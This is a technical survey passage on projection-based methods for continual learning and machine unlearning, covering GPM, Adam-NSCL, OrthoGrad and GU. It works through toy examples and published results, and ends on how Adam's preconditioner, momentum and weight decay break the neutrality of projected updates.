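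In a deep network, the guarantee depends on each layer receiving the same input as before. The first layer's input is the data, which training does not alter. If that layer's weight change satisfies the condition, the second layer's input is also unchanged, and the same argument applies to each later layer up to the output. If one layer is unprotected, every later layer receives some x′ instead of x, and ΔWx′ need not be zero. Changes to parameters other than the weights can also invalidate the guarantee. In *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, Saha, Garg and Roy (2021) used networks without bias terms, trained the normalisation parameters on the first task only, and in most experiments gave every task its own final classifier.

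The condition fits gradient descent well. Saha and colleagues start from the fact that the gradient of one example's loss with respect to W is δxᵀ, where δ lists the slopes of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. Every row of this matrix is a multiple of x, so gradients lie in the span of the inputs. Let the columns of M be an orthonormal basis for the retained inputs. Replacing the gradient matrix G by

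G(I − MMᵀ)

removes the part of every row that lies in the *input subspace*, and a plain gradient step then satisfies ΔWx = 0 for every retained x.

Protecting layer inputs gives a stronger guarantee than protecting gradients. The inner product of ΔW with a retained gradient δxᵀ is δᵀΔWx. Gradient projection makes this zero for one particular δ. Input projection makes the whole vector ΔWx zero, so the inner product is zero for every δ, whatever the label or loss function. Input projection also restricts the update far more. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, which has about 16.8 million weights, protecting 100 independent gradients removes 100 dimensions of possible movement, while protecting 100 independent inputs removes 409,600, or 2.4% of the total.

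For example, a layer might have two inputs, one output and weights w = (1, 1). Its input is x_f = (3, 4) for the forget example and x_r = (0, 2) for a retained example. If forgetting means lowering the output on x_f, the unprojected step goes along −x_f. Projection removes the step's second coordinate, because x_r lies along that axis.

| Change to the weights | Output on x_f | Output on x_r |
|---|---|---|
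| None | 7 | 2 |
| Unprojected, −0.1 × (3, 4) | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| Projected, −0.1 × (3, 0) | 6.1 | 2 |
| Projected, ten times larger, −1 × (3, 0) | −2 | 2 |

The projected step again causes less forgetting for its size, but the retained output stays at exactly 2 even when the step is ten times larger.

### When the inputs span the whole space

If a second retained example fed the layer x = (0.1, 2), the two retained inputs would span the plane, and only a zero change would satisfy the condition. The layer with 4,096 inputs likewise has no free direction left once it has to protect 4,096 linearly independent input vectors. A language model feeds each layer one input vector per token, so about 3,000 words of retained text could be enough to use up every direction.

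Retained inputs rarely use all directions equally, though, and practical methods protect only the most important ones. They place the inputs side by side in a matrix R and compute its singular value decomposition, which gives a set of perpendicular directions and, for each, a singular value that measures how strongly the inputs extend along it. Saha and colleagues' GPM (Gradient Projection Memory) keeps the fewest leading directions whose squared singular values make up at least a share ε of the total.

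For the inputs (0, 2) and (0.1, 2), the leading direction is about (0.025, 1.000) and accounts for 99.9% of the total. With ε = 0.99, GPM would protect that direction and leave the perpendicular one free. A projected step of size 0.1 then lowers the output on x_f by 0.84 and shifts the outputs on the two retained inputs by about 0.014 in opposite directions. The protection is only approximate, and the error grows in proportion to the total movement along the free direction.

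The threshold ε applies to squared lengths, so the unprotected part of the inputs can still have 10% of their typical length at ε = 0.99, and 22% at ε = 0.95. A large enough weight change along an unprotected direction can turn that remainder into a noticeable error. Saha and colleagues found that raising the threshold reduced both the interference in each layer and forgetting, but left less room for new tasks.

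With plain gradient descent on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, GPM reached an average accuracy of 72.5% with no measurable forgetting. A-GEM reached 64.0% and lost 15 points on old tasks. Training on all the tasks jointly gave 79.6%. On ten shuffled-digit tasks, GPM reached 93.9%, against 82.6% for OGD. It also used about 400 times less memory than OGD, because it stores directions in each layer's input space rather than in the space of all parameters. But after five unrelated image datasets, GPM had constrained 78% of the gradient space, and Saha and colleagues acknowledge that no new learning is possible once the memory is full.

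Adam-NSCL (2021) computes the free directions directly. It accumulates the *covariance* of each layer's inputs, a fixed-size matrix that summarises which directions they use, and looks for its null space, the directions in which old inputs have no component. *Towards Better Plasticity-Stability Trade-off in Incremental Learning* (2021) writes the update as the gradient multiplied by UUᵀ, where the columns of U are the covariance's eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero. In practice few eigenvalues are exactly zero, so Adam-NSCL uses the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues.

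*LibContinual* (2025), a software library and survey, says that this update strictly avoids interference with earlier features, but that is true only if the null space is exact. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) lists forgetting of 3.0 points for Adam-NSCL on ten CIFAR-100 tasks and 7.2 points on 25 TinyImageNet tasks. Elastic weight consolidation, an older method that only penalises changes to important weights, forgot slightly less, at 2.8 and 6.7 points. Adam-NSCL had higher average accuracy, at 75.0% against 70.8% on CIFAR-100 and 59.1% against 52.3% on TinyImageNet. The approximate null space thus seems to have helped the network learn new tasks more than retain old ones.

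More recent work looks for free directions without retained examples. *Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* (2025) decomposes the weights and confines each new update to directions that the current weights barely use. This weakens the guarantee, because retained inputs may still have components along those directions, and if they do, the update will change the outputs on those inputs.

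### Input subspaces in unlearning and editing

Two unlearning methods from 2024, projected-gradient unlearning (PGU) by Hoang and colleagues and null-space calibration (UNSC) by Chen and colleagues, applied the input-subspace idea to image classifiers. Both need remaining data because they look for update directions that those data do not use.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) dropped that requirement in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy Adversarial Data Generation*. Their method, ZS-PAG, needs only the trained classifier and the images to forget. It perturbs each forget image slightly until the classifier assigns it to the second most likely class, then uses the result as a stand-in for a retained image of that class. It runs the stand-ins through the network, computes an input subspace for each class and layer as GPM does, and projects the forgetting updates away from all of these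 subspaces. It also relabels the forget images so that training on the new labels should help the remaining classes.

In the most informative test, Chen and colleagues started with a network trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. It had 95.5% accuracy on the classes to keep and 91.3% on the class to forget. To isolate the effect of projection, they trained the network on random labels for the forget class with and without it.

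| Forgetting update | Accuracy on remaining classes | Accuracy on forgotten class |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels, no projection | 80.4% | 5.9% |
| Random labels, random subspace | 59.1% | 1.2% |
| Random labels, subspace from the stand-ins | 95.0% | 1.5% |

The projection recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy without visibly reducing forgetting, and the random control shows that the choice of subspace matters. The reason a random subspace did worse than no projection is less clear. The full method, with its chosen labels, reached 95.6% and 0.2%.

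Zero accuracy on a class is a weak test of forgetting, since a network can reach it by changing only its last layer. When Chen and colleagues removed three SVHN classes, they also trained an attacker to detect whether a forgotten image had been in the training data. The attacker's accuracy was 68% on the original model, 48% after ZS-PAG and 39% on a model retrained without those classes, so some trace probably remained. The stand-ins may contribute to this because they are forget images with a little noise added, so their inputs to the earliest layers must be almost the same as those of the forget images. Protecting these inputs limits how much the early layers can change their processing of the forgotten class, so more of the forgetting has to happen in later layers.

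*FG-OrIU* (Feng, Tu and colleagues, 2026) handles a series of deletion requests and computes one subspace for the classes to forget and another for the classes to keep. One loss term pushes the features of forgotten classes out of their old subspace, and another holds the features of the remaining classes inside theirs. According to the paper's text, the method also projects the gradient G onto the forget subspace and then removes the part that lies in the retain subspace. If P_f and P_r are the projection matrices for the two subspaces, this gives GP_f(I − P_r), so the weight update ΔW satisfies ΔWx = 0 for any input x in the retain subspace.

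The printed formula subtracts both unwanted parts from the original gradient, which gives GP_f − GP_r. The two versions give the same result if G lies entirely in the forget subspace. But the loss also includes a term for the remaining classes, and the gradient of that term lies largely in the retain subspace. If the two subspaces are perpendicular, the printed formula reverses the retained part of the gradient instead of removing it.

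On a face-recognition network with 100 identities, Feng and colleagues removed 20 identities at a time. After the first round, accuracy on the removed 20 fell to zero, while accuracy on the other 80 stayed at 74.3%. Without the retain projection, accuracy on those 80 was 71.5%. The gap was smaller in the second round, at 75.5% with the projection and 74.0% without it. The projection therefore still helps when a retain loss and feature constraints are already in place, but only by a few points.

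Feng and colleagues say their method makes forgetting irreversible. They reconstructed images from the network's features and found almost no resemblance to the originals. They also trained a new classifier on top of the frozen network, and it did not recover the forgotten identities. With earlier methods, a new classifier recovered 15% to 70% of the original performance. Both tests are stronger than an accuracy score, but they leave the unlearned network's weights fixed, and someone who has the model could retrain those weights too.

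AlphaEdit (2025) applies the input constraint to *knowledge editing*, which replaces single facts in a language model. It projects the weight change for a new fact onto the null space of inputs associated with knowledge to preserve. The argument above also shows what such an edit costs. Write x_⊥ for the part of the edited fact's input outside the protected subspace. The smallest weight change that shifts the layer's output by Δy and leaves the protected inputs alone has size

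‖Δy‖ / ‖x_⊥‖

In the two-input example, x_⊥ = (3, 0), and lowering the output on x_f by 4 takes a change of length 1.33, compared with 0.8 without protection. If a fact's input lies almost entirely in the protected subspace, the required change becomes very large. This amplifies every error from directions the method left out or from knowledge its sample of inputs did not cover.

In language-model unlearning, Zhou and colleagues' GU protects gradients. They criticise approaches that construct feature subspaces in advance, because these don't capture how forgetting and retention interact at the moment of the update. The objection is partly valid for input subspaces computed once at the start. Such a subspace stays valid if the projection is exact at every layer, because the retained inputs never change. But if a threshold makes the projection inexact, small errors in early layers gradually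 alter the inputs of later ones, and the subspace becomes outdated.

### Where the analogy breaks

A continual learner adds knowledge, so it can use any direction outside the protected subspace that lets the network produce the right outputs on the new task. That subspace starts out empty and grows with each task. In unlearning, the protected subspace should from the start cover everything the model knows except the forget set, and the knowledge to remove may already lie inside it.

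In the two-input example, the output of 7 on x_f consists of 3 from the first weight and 4 from the second, and the retained example fixes the second weight. Projected steps can therefore bring the output to zero only by moving the first weight to −4/3, which offsets the 4 without removing it. A paraphrase of the forgotten example that fed the layer (1, 4) would still produce an output of about 2.7, and an input of (0, 4) would produce the full 4. This offset would be harmless when learning a new task in continual learning, where only the task's outputs matter, but in unlearning it leaves the knowledge recoverable through rephrased questions or by anyone who can move the first weight back.

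Whether this counts as a failure depends on the goal. If the goal is to match a layer retrained from zero weights on the retained example alone, it does not. Gradient descent would bring the retrained layer to w = (0, 1), which still gives the shared output of 4 on the forget input, and projected steps can reach the same weights. More generally, if a single linear layer fits all its training data perfectly and the retrained layer fits the retained data perfectly, both produce the same outputs on the retained inputs. The difference between their weights then satisfies ΔWx = 0 for every retained input x, so it lies entirely in the free directions, and projected steps can turn one layer into the other. The forgetting loss must still make the updates stop at the right point, which gradient ascent does not do. If the goal is full removal, as it is for Wang and colleagues, the shared 4 must also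 be removed, and no projected step can remove it.

The favourable case is weaker for deep networks. The forget set helped shape the features that earlier layers compute, and later layers receive the retained data through those features. Protecting a later layer's current inputs means preserving these features, including whatever the forget set contributed to them. A network retrained without the forget set would have learned different features, so its later layers would receive different inputs. The weight change needed to reach that network will therefore generally violate the constraint.

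## Estimating the directions to protect from limited retain data

Projection makes a step orthogonal to the retain gradients that a method has measured, and to no others. Take a retained example whose gradient g was not among them, and split g into a part inside the protected span and a remainder e outside it. The projected direction u⊥ is orthogonal to the first part, so to first order the loss on this example changes by

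η g · u⊥ = η e · u⊥

Similarly, *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) points out that a projected update has no first-order effect on the average retain loss when the sampled span contains the average retain gradient, and that otherwise the effect depends on the part of that gradient outside the span.

### The size of the error

If θ is the angle between g and the protected span, the remainder e has length ‖g‖ sin θ, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

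|η g · u⊥| ≤ η ‖g‖ ‖u⊥‖ sin θ

Zhou and colleagues state that when a subspace estimated from samples is used in place of the true one, the departure from neutrality is at most proportional to the sine of the angle between the two subspaces.

In the running example, u = (3, 4), g_r = (0, 2) and η = 0.1. Suppose the retain direction estimated from a noisy sample is (−0.28, 0.96), 16 degrees from the true direction. The projected direction is then (3.84, 1.12), and the retain loss rises by 0.22, compared with 0.8 without projection. An equal error in the opposite direction, (0.28, 0.96), would lower the retain loss by 0.10. Random errors can therefore partly cancel over many steps if each step uses a fresh sample, but errors caused by knowledge missing from the retain set do not cancel.

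The bound is useful only for a particular gradient, such as the average over a fresh batch of retained data, and not for a whole subspace. If the retained gradients span 3,000 dimensions and the method protects 32, some direction in that span is perpendicular to all 32. The largest angle between the two subspaces is then 90 degrees, and its sine is 1, the largest possible value.

### One averaged gradient or one per example

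A method can protect one direction, the average gradient of a retain batch, or it can protect the gradient of every example in the batch, which takes as many directions as there are examples. The average over a small batch can be a poor estimate of the true average. Suppose each example's gradient is the true average plus an unrelated error ten times as long. Averaging n examples shrinks the error by a factor of √n, so the sine of the angle between the estimated and true averages is 0.87 for a batch of 32, 0.53 for 256 and 0.10 for 10,000.

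If the errors were unrelated, protecting each example separately would not bring the span any closer to the true average. The best combination of the sampled gradients would be their plain average, which the method that needs less computation already protects. The argument for protecting each example is that retained examples fall into groups that share directions. With the two retained gradients used earlier, (1, 2) and (−1, 2), the average has a first coordinate of zero, although moving along that coordinate harms one of the two examples. Protecting both gradients also protects unseen examples that resemble either one.

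### OrthoGrad

Shamsian and colleagues designed OrthoGrad for small retain sets. It protects every example in the retain batch, and they derived it from the surface on which every retained loss stays constant.

1. Draw a batch from the forget set and compute h, the average gradient of the ordinary training loss.
2. Draw a batch of k retained examples and compute a separate gradient for each. These form the columns of a matrix G_r.
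3. Apply a QR decomposition, which writes G_r as QR. The columns q₁, …, q_k of Q are orthonormal and span the same space as the gradients, and R is a triangular matrix that the method does not need. The result is the same basis that Gram–Schmidt would give.
4. Project: h⊥ = h − Σ (h · q_i) q_i.
5. Compute the mean retain gradient ḡ_r, and move the parameters by

d = η [(1 − α) h⊥ − α ḡ_r]

Here α, between 0 and 1, sets the share of ordinary training on the retain batch. As with GU's repair term, this training lowers the average loss on the batch to first order. The next step draws new batches and builds a new basis.

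OrthoGrad usually applies these steps to *low-rank adapters* (LoRA) instead of the full weights. LoRA freezes each chosen weight matrix W and adds a product BA of two thin matrices, so training changes only A and B. Shamsian and colleagues use rank 8 and merge the product into W at the end. LoRA limits how far unlearning can change the model, with or without projection.

### Forgetting a speaker

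Shamsian and colleagues tested these ingredients separately on Whisper-Tiny, a small speech-recognition model. They chose one speaker from LibriSpeech to forget and used a random 10% of the remaining training recordings as the retain set. They measured word error rate, capped at 100%. The goal was a high error on the forgotten speaker, and each run stopped once that error passed 75% on the recordings used for forgetting. The figures below give the average and spread across five speakers.

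| Version | Error on new recordings of the forgotten speaker | Error on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.06 ± 6.39 | 11.08 |
| Averaged gradient, full weights | 64.25 ± 35.48 | 29.42 ± 14.07 |
| Per-example gradients, full weights | 96.40 ± 7.04 | 26.87 ± 0.60 |
| Averaged gradient, LoRA | 63.27 ± 35.43 | 41.21 ± 25.67 |
| Per-example gradients, LoRA | 81.16 ± 23.97 | 16.36 ± 0.32 |
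| Full method: per-example, LoRA, retain training | 98.53 ± 3.28 | 13.98 ± 0.58 |

With full weights, per-example protection hardly improved the average test error but made results far more consistent across speakers. With LoRA, it improved both. The averaged versions did more damage and also forgot less on new recordings of the speaker being forgotten.

Projection accounts for only part of the result. Per-example projection on the full weights still more than doubled the test error. Switching to LoRA lowered the error by 10.5 points, and the full method, which also trains on the retain data, lowered it by another 2.4. The ablation has no run with LoRA and retain training but no projection. The closest comparison is NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent with retain training and had a test error of 85.90%. GDR-GMA, which projects averaged gradients when they conflict, had an error of 32.52%.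 Projection therefore probably contributed a good deal, but with only five speakers and separately tuned methods, the exact amount is unclear.

The stopping rule also complicates the comparison, because the runs did not stop at equal forgetting. The error on the forgotten speaker stayed low for many epochs and then jumped, often past the threshold and close to 100% within a single epoch. Raising this error is also a different goal from matching a retrained model. The original model's error on unfamiliar speakers was about 11%, so a model retrained without one speaker would presumably still transcribe that person well.

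### The same comparison on images

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Shamsian and colleagues made an image classifier forget 5,000 random training images, using another 5,000 as the retain set. The goal was to lower accuracy on the forgotten images to the level of unseen images, which was 82%. All the versions came within a point of that target, so their test accuracies are easier to compare than the speech results. With full weights, test accuracy was 70.1% using the averaged gradient and 71.8% using per-example gradients. With LoRA, it was 71.4% and 72.0%, and the full method reached 73.3%. Per-example protection therefore improved test accuracy by less than two points, and every version ended more than eight points below the original 82.0%.

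*Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* also found a benefit from more directions. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy gap was smaller with two, four or eight sampled retain gradients than with one. But the runs with several gradients also used a simplified update, and the single-gradient result came from the main experiment, so the number of directions was not the only difference.

The mix of classes in each retain batch also matters. When Shamsian and colleagues removed a whole CIFAR-10 class, mixed retain batches scored 0.045 and single-class batches scored 0.057 on an average of the relative loss of test accuracy and the relative distance from the forgetting target (lower is better). They suggest that mixed batches make optimization smoother. A simpler explanation is that gradients from one class leave the other classes poorly protected at that step.

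### How much forgetting survives

Shamsian and colleagues measured how much of the forget gradient remained after projection on CIFAR-10. The ratio ‖h⊥‖ / ‖h‖ averaged 0.241 when removing a class and 0.229 when removing random images, and they conclude that enough of the gradient remains. But this ratio is sin φ, and the forget gain without rescaling is proportional to sin² φ, so projection left only 5% to 6% of the gain per unit of step size. Rescaling the step to its original length would leave 23% to 24%. In the random-image experiments α was 0.9, so the projected forget gradient was scaled to about 2% of the original gradient's length in the step.

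The random-image figure is also indirect evidence about coverage. Randomly chosen forget images come from the same distribution as the retained ones, so at the start of a run their average gradient should resemble that of an unseen retain batch. If so, at most 256 retain gradients captured about 95% of the squared length of an unseen batch's average gradient. A random subspace of the same size would have captured almost nothing, so gradients on this ten-class problem are highly structured. The estimate is rough because the figure averages over the whole run, and the forget images become less like the retained ones as unlearning proceeds. It is also weak evidence about single examples, whose gradients vary more than averages.

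### Substitute retain data

Companies often release a model without its training data, so anyone who wants to unlearn something from it has to find a substitute retain set. Shamsian and colleagues simulated this situation with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They took retain images of the same ten classes from ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, and shrank them to the size of CIFAR-10 images. The forget and test images came from CIFAR-10.

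With substitute retain images, test accuracy fell from 81.97% to 68.41% when OrthoGrad removed random images, and to 68.94% when it removed a class. These were still the best results among the methods that forgot successfully. With genuine CIFAR-10 retain images, test accuracy was 73.35% and 74.87%, about five and six points higher. Using all the remaining training images as the retain set gave 73.34% and 75.67%, so the source of the retain data mattered more than the amount in these runs.

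Part of the accuracy lost in class removal is unavoidable, because the test set still contains the removed class. A classifier that got every image of one average class wrong and kept its accuracy on the other classes would score about 74%.

In the random-image experiment, ordinary training on the substitute images, with no forgetting term, gave results similar to OrthoGrad's. Accuracy ended at 78.6% on the forget set and 67.8% on the test set, compared with 81.0% and 68.4% for OrthoGrad. Retain training has most of the weight in OrthoGrad's image experiments, so much of its apparent forgetting, and of the damage to test accuracy, may come from adapting to the new images. Class removal is a clearer test. Ordinary training left 29% accuracy on the removed class, while OrthoGrad left less than 1% and still kept higher test accuracy.

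Before unlearning, the classifier correctly labeled only 49% of the substitute images, compared with 96% of its own training images. The loss gradients on the substitutes are therefore probably larger than those on the data they replace, and may point in different directions. The substitutes also came from the same classes as the original data, which made the test easier than many real cases, where nobody knows what the training data contained.

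### ImageNet

Shamsian and colleagues ran larger tests on ImageNet's thousand classes, using 10,000 retained images and two networks, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT). They compared OrthoGrad with GDR-GMA and selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which shrinks the weights most closely tied to the forget set. Each cell gives accuracy on the forget set, then on the test set.

| Task | Original | OrthoGrad | GDR-GMA | SSD |
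|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 random images, ResNet-18 | 79.0 / 69.8 | 70.0 / 67.6 | 67.4 / 67.0 | 76.3 / 67.1 |
| 5,000 random images, ViT | 94.3 / 81.1 | 81.0 / 78.2 | 80.4 / 75.5 | 93.5 / 80.4 |
| One class, ResNet-18 | 91.8 / 69.8 | 0.5 / 67.3 | 0.7 / 64.7 | 0.0 / 69.1 |
| One class, ViT | 98.1 / 81.1 | 0.1 / 80.7 | 0.2 / 77.0 | 0.0 / 80.9 |

OrthoGrad did best at forgetting random images, where the target is the original test accuracy, while SSD barely forgot them. SSD did better at removing a whole class, with test accuracy almost two points higher than OrthoGrad's on ResNet-18 and 0.2 points higher on the ViT. This may be because a whole class depends on weights that a method can find and shrink, so there is less need to keep many small updates from disturbing the retained knowledge.

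OrthoGrad also outperformed the other methods at forgetting random images, at every retain-set size from 1,000 to 200,000. Its advantage over GDR-GMA's averaged projection narrowed when the forget set grew. With 50,000 images to forget and 10,000 retained, ResNet-18's test accuracy was 63.5% after OrthoGrad and 63.3% after GDR-GMA. With 150,000 to forget, it was 62.2% and 62.1%.

### Memory and compute

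Storing per-example gradients takes a lot of memory. The ViT has 86 million parameters, so a batch of 256 gradients in 32-bit precision takes about 88 gigabytes. With LoRA, the model has only 884,000 trainable parameters, and the same batch takes 0.9 gigabytes. Shamsian and colleagues report that LoRA cut the computation for one step from 29.8 to 17.7 trillion operations. The QR decomposition went from 2.86 trillion operations to 0.03 trillion, so most of the reduction came from computing gradients for fewer parameters.

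On the ViT, a full OrthoGrad run took 2,657 seconds to forget random images and 1,239 seconds to forget a class. GDR-GMA took 1,105 and 654 seconds, and SSD took 623 and 643. SCAR, a method based on distances between image features, took 11,829 and 4,917. OrthoGrad's per-example protection thus took roughly twice as long as GDR-GMA's averaged projection.

Protecting layer inputs takes much less memory than protecting full gradients. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) stores r input directions per layer, each with one number per input, while a full gradient has one number per weight. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a single gradient takes as much memory as 4,096 input directions, which is enough to span the entire input space. For each deletion request, the method builds its basis with one extra forward pass over the data, followed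 by matrix decompositions.

Input protection also combines easily with LoRA. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) removes the protected part of each layer's input before the adapter receives it. If the columns of U are an orthonormal basis for the main directions of the retained inputs, the adapter's contribution to the layer's output on an input x is

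BA(I − UUᵀ)x

and this is zero whenever x lies in the protected subspace. The subspace still comes from a sample, so an unseen retained input can fall partly outside it. Chen and colleagues likewise expect the number of stand-in images per class to change the subspaces their method finds, and with them its performance.

### Why a few dozen gradients cover little of a language model

The 10% TOFU task leaves 3,600 retained question-and-answer pairs, so a batch of 32 per-example gradients protects the loss on fewer than 1% of them at each step. OrthoGrad draws a new batch every step, but each pair still goes without direct protection for most of the run. In the ImageNet experiments, which used batches of 128, each retained image was in the batch about once every 78 steps.

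Even for the sampled pairs, the constraint only keeps the loss on each answer fixed to first order. That loss is a single number combining the log-probabilities of the answer's correct tokens, while a language model assigns probabilities to more than 100,000 possible tokens at each position. A step that satisfies the constraint can make a name in the answer less likely and the grammatical words around it more likely, so that the model answers wrongly even though the loss is unchanged.

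TOFU is also far narrower than the knowledge a developer wants to keep. A gradient computed on an invented author's biography may protect other biographies of the same form, but we have little reason to expect it to protect chemistry, translation or programming. Different subjects probably share some directions because they use the same grammar and the same weights, and the CIFAR-10 measurement shows that a sample can cover much more than its own examples. But that network had only ten classes to preserve. A useful test for a language model would compute gradients on fresh retained text from many subjects and measure how much of their length lies in the protected span. The published ablations of GU do not include this measurement.

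### GU's running basis

Zhou and colleagues consider OrthoGrad's per-example gradients and QR step too computationally demanding for large language models, and did not run it as a baseline. GU instead builds each tensor's basis gradually. At intervals, it computes one gradient of the average retain loss on a small batch and uses Gram–Schmidt to remove the part already in the basis's span. It adds the resulting vector only if a large enough share of the gradient remains and the basis holds fewer than k vectors.

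GU's main theorem concerns the span of all retained examples' gradients, but this procedure protects only a few batch-averaged gradients computed at different steps of the run. Keeping old vectors covers more directions than using the latest batch alone, although those vectors were computed on earlier versions of the model. The published description includes no rule for dropping vectors, so, taken literally, later refreshes change nothing once the basis is full.

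*Towards Continual Learning* (2026) protects the leading directions of a model's weights and can recompute them from scratch every 10 or 100 steps. Each recomputation opens new directions for learning but can expose directions that were originally protected, so the method preserves the original model slightly less well than with a fixed set.

In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues varied the size limit k with the forgetting method SimNPO on a one-billion-parameter Llama model.

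| Setting | Extraction strength, forget set | Model utility | Extra time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO alone | 0.28 | 0.59 | – | 20.3 GB |
| With GU, k = 1 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 1.3% | 20.3 GB |
| With GU, k = 8 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 2.2% | 21.0 GB |
| With GU, k = 32 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 3.0% | 21.2 GB |

GU clearly needs little compute, and a limit of one vector per tensor worked almost as well as a limit of 32. Zhou and colleagues conclude that small ranks are enough and that returns diminish beyond 16. The results only weakly support this, because they include no run with k = 16 and don't include extraction strength on the retain set, which should show better protection most clearly. Model utility can hide damage to retained knowledge. According to the appendix, the experiments also vary the refresh frequency, but every reported run uses the same setting, so they give no evidence about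 how often to refresh.

The memory figures give another reason to doubt the comparison between k = 8 and k = 32. One transformer block of this model has about 61 million weights, so 32 vectors for that block alone would take 3.9 gigabytes in the 16-bit precision GU uses, but peak memory rose by only 0.9 gigabytes. Either part of the basis sat outside the GPU's memory, or it held far fewer vectors than the limit allowed. If it held fewer, the two runs may have protected almost the same directions, and their equal scores would be weak evidence about how many directions need protecting in a language model.

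## Adaptive optimizers and the projected gradient

The guarantees so far assume that the model moves along the projected direction, as it does under plain gradient descent. Developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, which generally move the model in a different direction. The retain loss can therefore change even if a step along the projected direction would have left it unchanged.

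### How Adam changes the direction

For each weight j, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient (the *momentum*) and one of its square:

m_j ← β₁ m_j + (1 − β₁) g_j

v_j ← β₂ v_j + (1 − β₂) g_j²

The usual settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. Adam corrects both averages for having started at zero, then moves the weight by −η m_j / (√v_j + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The diagonal matrix M with entries 1/(√v_j + ε) is Adam's *preconditioner*, and the step is d = −ηMm.

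Leave momentum aside for now, so that m is just the current gradient. If g⊥ is a projected gradient, then

g_r · d = −η g_r · (M g⊥)

The inner product g_r · g⊥ is a sum with one term per weight, and projection makes the positive and negative terms cancel. M multiplies each term by a different number, so in general they no longer cancel.

Suppose M = diag(1, 0.1), the retain gradient is g_r = (1, 1) and the forget gradient is g_f = (−1, 0). Without projection, Adam's step is η(1, 0), which raises the retain loss by 1.0η. Ordinary projection turns the forget gradient into (−0.5, 0.5), which is orthogonal to g_r. Adam then shrinks the second coordinate, so the step is η(0.5, −0.05) and the retain loss rises by 0.45η, almost half the increase without projection.

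The distortion is greatest on the first step of a fresh optimizer. On that step v_j equals g_j², so Adam moves every weight by η whatever the gradient's size, and only the gradient's sign determines the direction. If the projected direction of movement is (−0.4, 0.2) and the retain gradient is (1, 2), the two are orthogonal, but Adam's first step is η(−1, 1), which raises the retain loss by η.

Adam also cancels the shortening that projection causes. If projection makes every gradient a quarter as long, Adam's divisor √v is also a quarter as large, so the steps keep their usual length. This happens even when what remains of the gradient is mostly noise.

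### Making the step itself neutral

The correct condition is g_r · d = 0, where d is the actual change in the parameters. One way to meet it is to choose the projection coefficient with M already in the formula. Requiring g_r · M(g_f − c g_r) = 0 gives

c = (g_r · M g_f) / (g_r · M g_r)

This is ordinary projection in coordinates scaled by √M. The method multiplies both gradients by √M, projects, multiplies the result by the inverse of √M, and passes it to Adam. In the example, the gradient passed to Adam is (−0.09, 0.91), and the resulting step, η(0.09, −0.09), is neutral. With several retain gradients, the method applies the same scaling before constructing the orthonormal basis.

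The other way is to compute the full Adam update and then remove its component along g_r. Adam-NSCL does this in continual learning, with input subspaces in place of g_r. In the example, removing that component changes the update from η(1, 0) to η(0.5, −0.5).

| Rule | Step, divided by η | Change in forget loss | Change in retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | (1, 0) | −1.00η | +1.00η |
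| Ordinary projection, then Adam | (0.5, −0.05) | −0.50η | +0.45η |
| Projection scaled by √M, then Adam | (0.09, −0.09) | −0.09η | 0 |
| Adam, then projection of the update | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.50η | 0 |

Projecting the finished update looks better here only because its step is 5.5 times longer. With two weights and one constraint, both neutral steps lie on the same line. The longer one moves the second weight by 0.5η, although Adam had scaled down that weight's updates because its gradients had been large.

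Projecting the finished update can reverse the forgetting by raising the forget loss. With g_f = (−0.5, −1), Adam's step is η(0.5, 0.1) and its projection is η(0.2, −0.2), which raises the forget loss by 0.1η. Square-root scaling gives a step in the opposite direction to this projection and lowers the forget loss by 0.02η. Without momentum, square-root scaling can never raise the forget loss to first order, because the change is −η times the squared length of the projected gradient in the scaled coordinates.

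Square-root scaling has a weakness of its own. Adam updates v with the gradient it receives, so M changes slightly between the projection and the step, and by a lot in the first few steps. A combined rule avoids this by correcting the finished update along M g_r:

d′ = d − (g_r · d / g_r · M g_r) M g_r

Here M can be the preconditioner Adam just used. If M is frozen and there is no momentum, the step is the same as with square-root scaling. The step stays neutral whatever else d includes.

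The null-space version of LoRA does not need this correction, because its constraint holds for all values of the adapter's weights, regardless of how the optimizer updates them.

### Momentum, weight decay and clipping

With β₁ = 0.9, the current gradient makes up only a tenth of the momentum once the average has settled. The rest comes from earlier gradients, each orthogonal to the retain gradient at its own step but not necessarily to the current retain gradient.

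Suppose the momentum has settled at (3, 0) while the retain gradient was (0, 2), and the next batch has a retain gradient of (1, 2). Projecting u = (3, 4) against the new gradient gives (0.8, −0.4), so the new momentum is 0.9 × (3, 0) + 0.1 × (0.8, −0.4) = (2.78, −0.04). Even with no preconditioner, a step along this momentum raises the retain loss on the new batch by 2.7η, compared with 11η if the method had never projected. This error partly cancels across batches, as other sampling errors do, unless the model has moved and the true retain gradient has changed direction. Projecting the momentum, or the final update, against the current retain gradient fixes the problem.

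AdamW's weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, separately from the gradient. This adds −ηw g_r · θ to the change in the retain loss, where w is the decay coefficient. This term can have either sign, but it is probably positive for a model trained to convergence with weight decay, because there the training gradient balances the decay, and shrinking the weights raises the training loss. The effect per step is small. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a coefficient of 0.01, a thousand steps shrink the weights by 0.01%.

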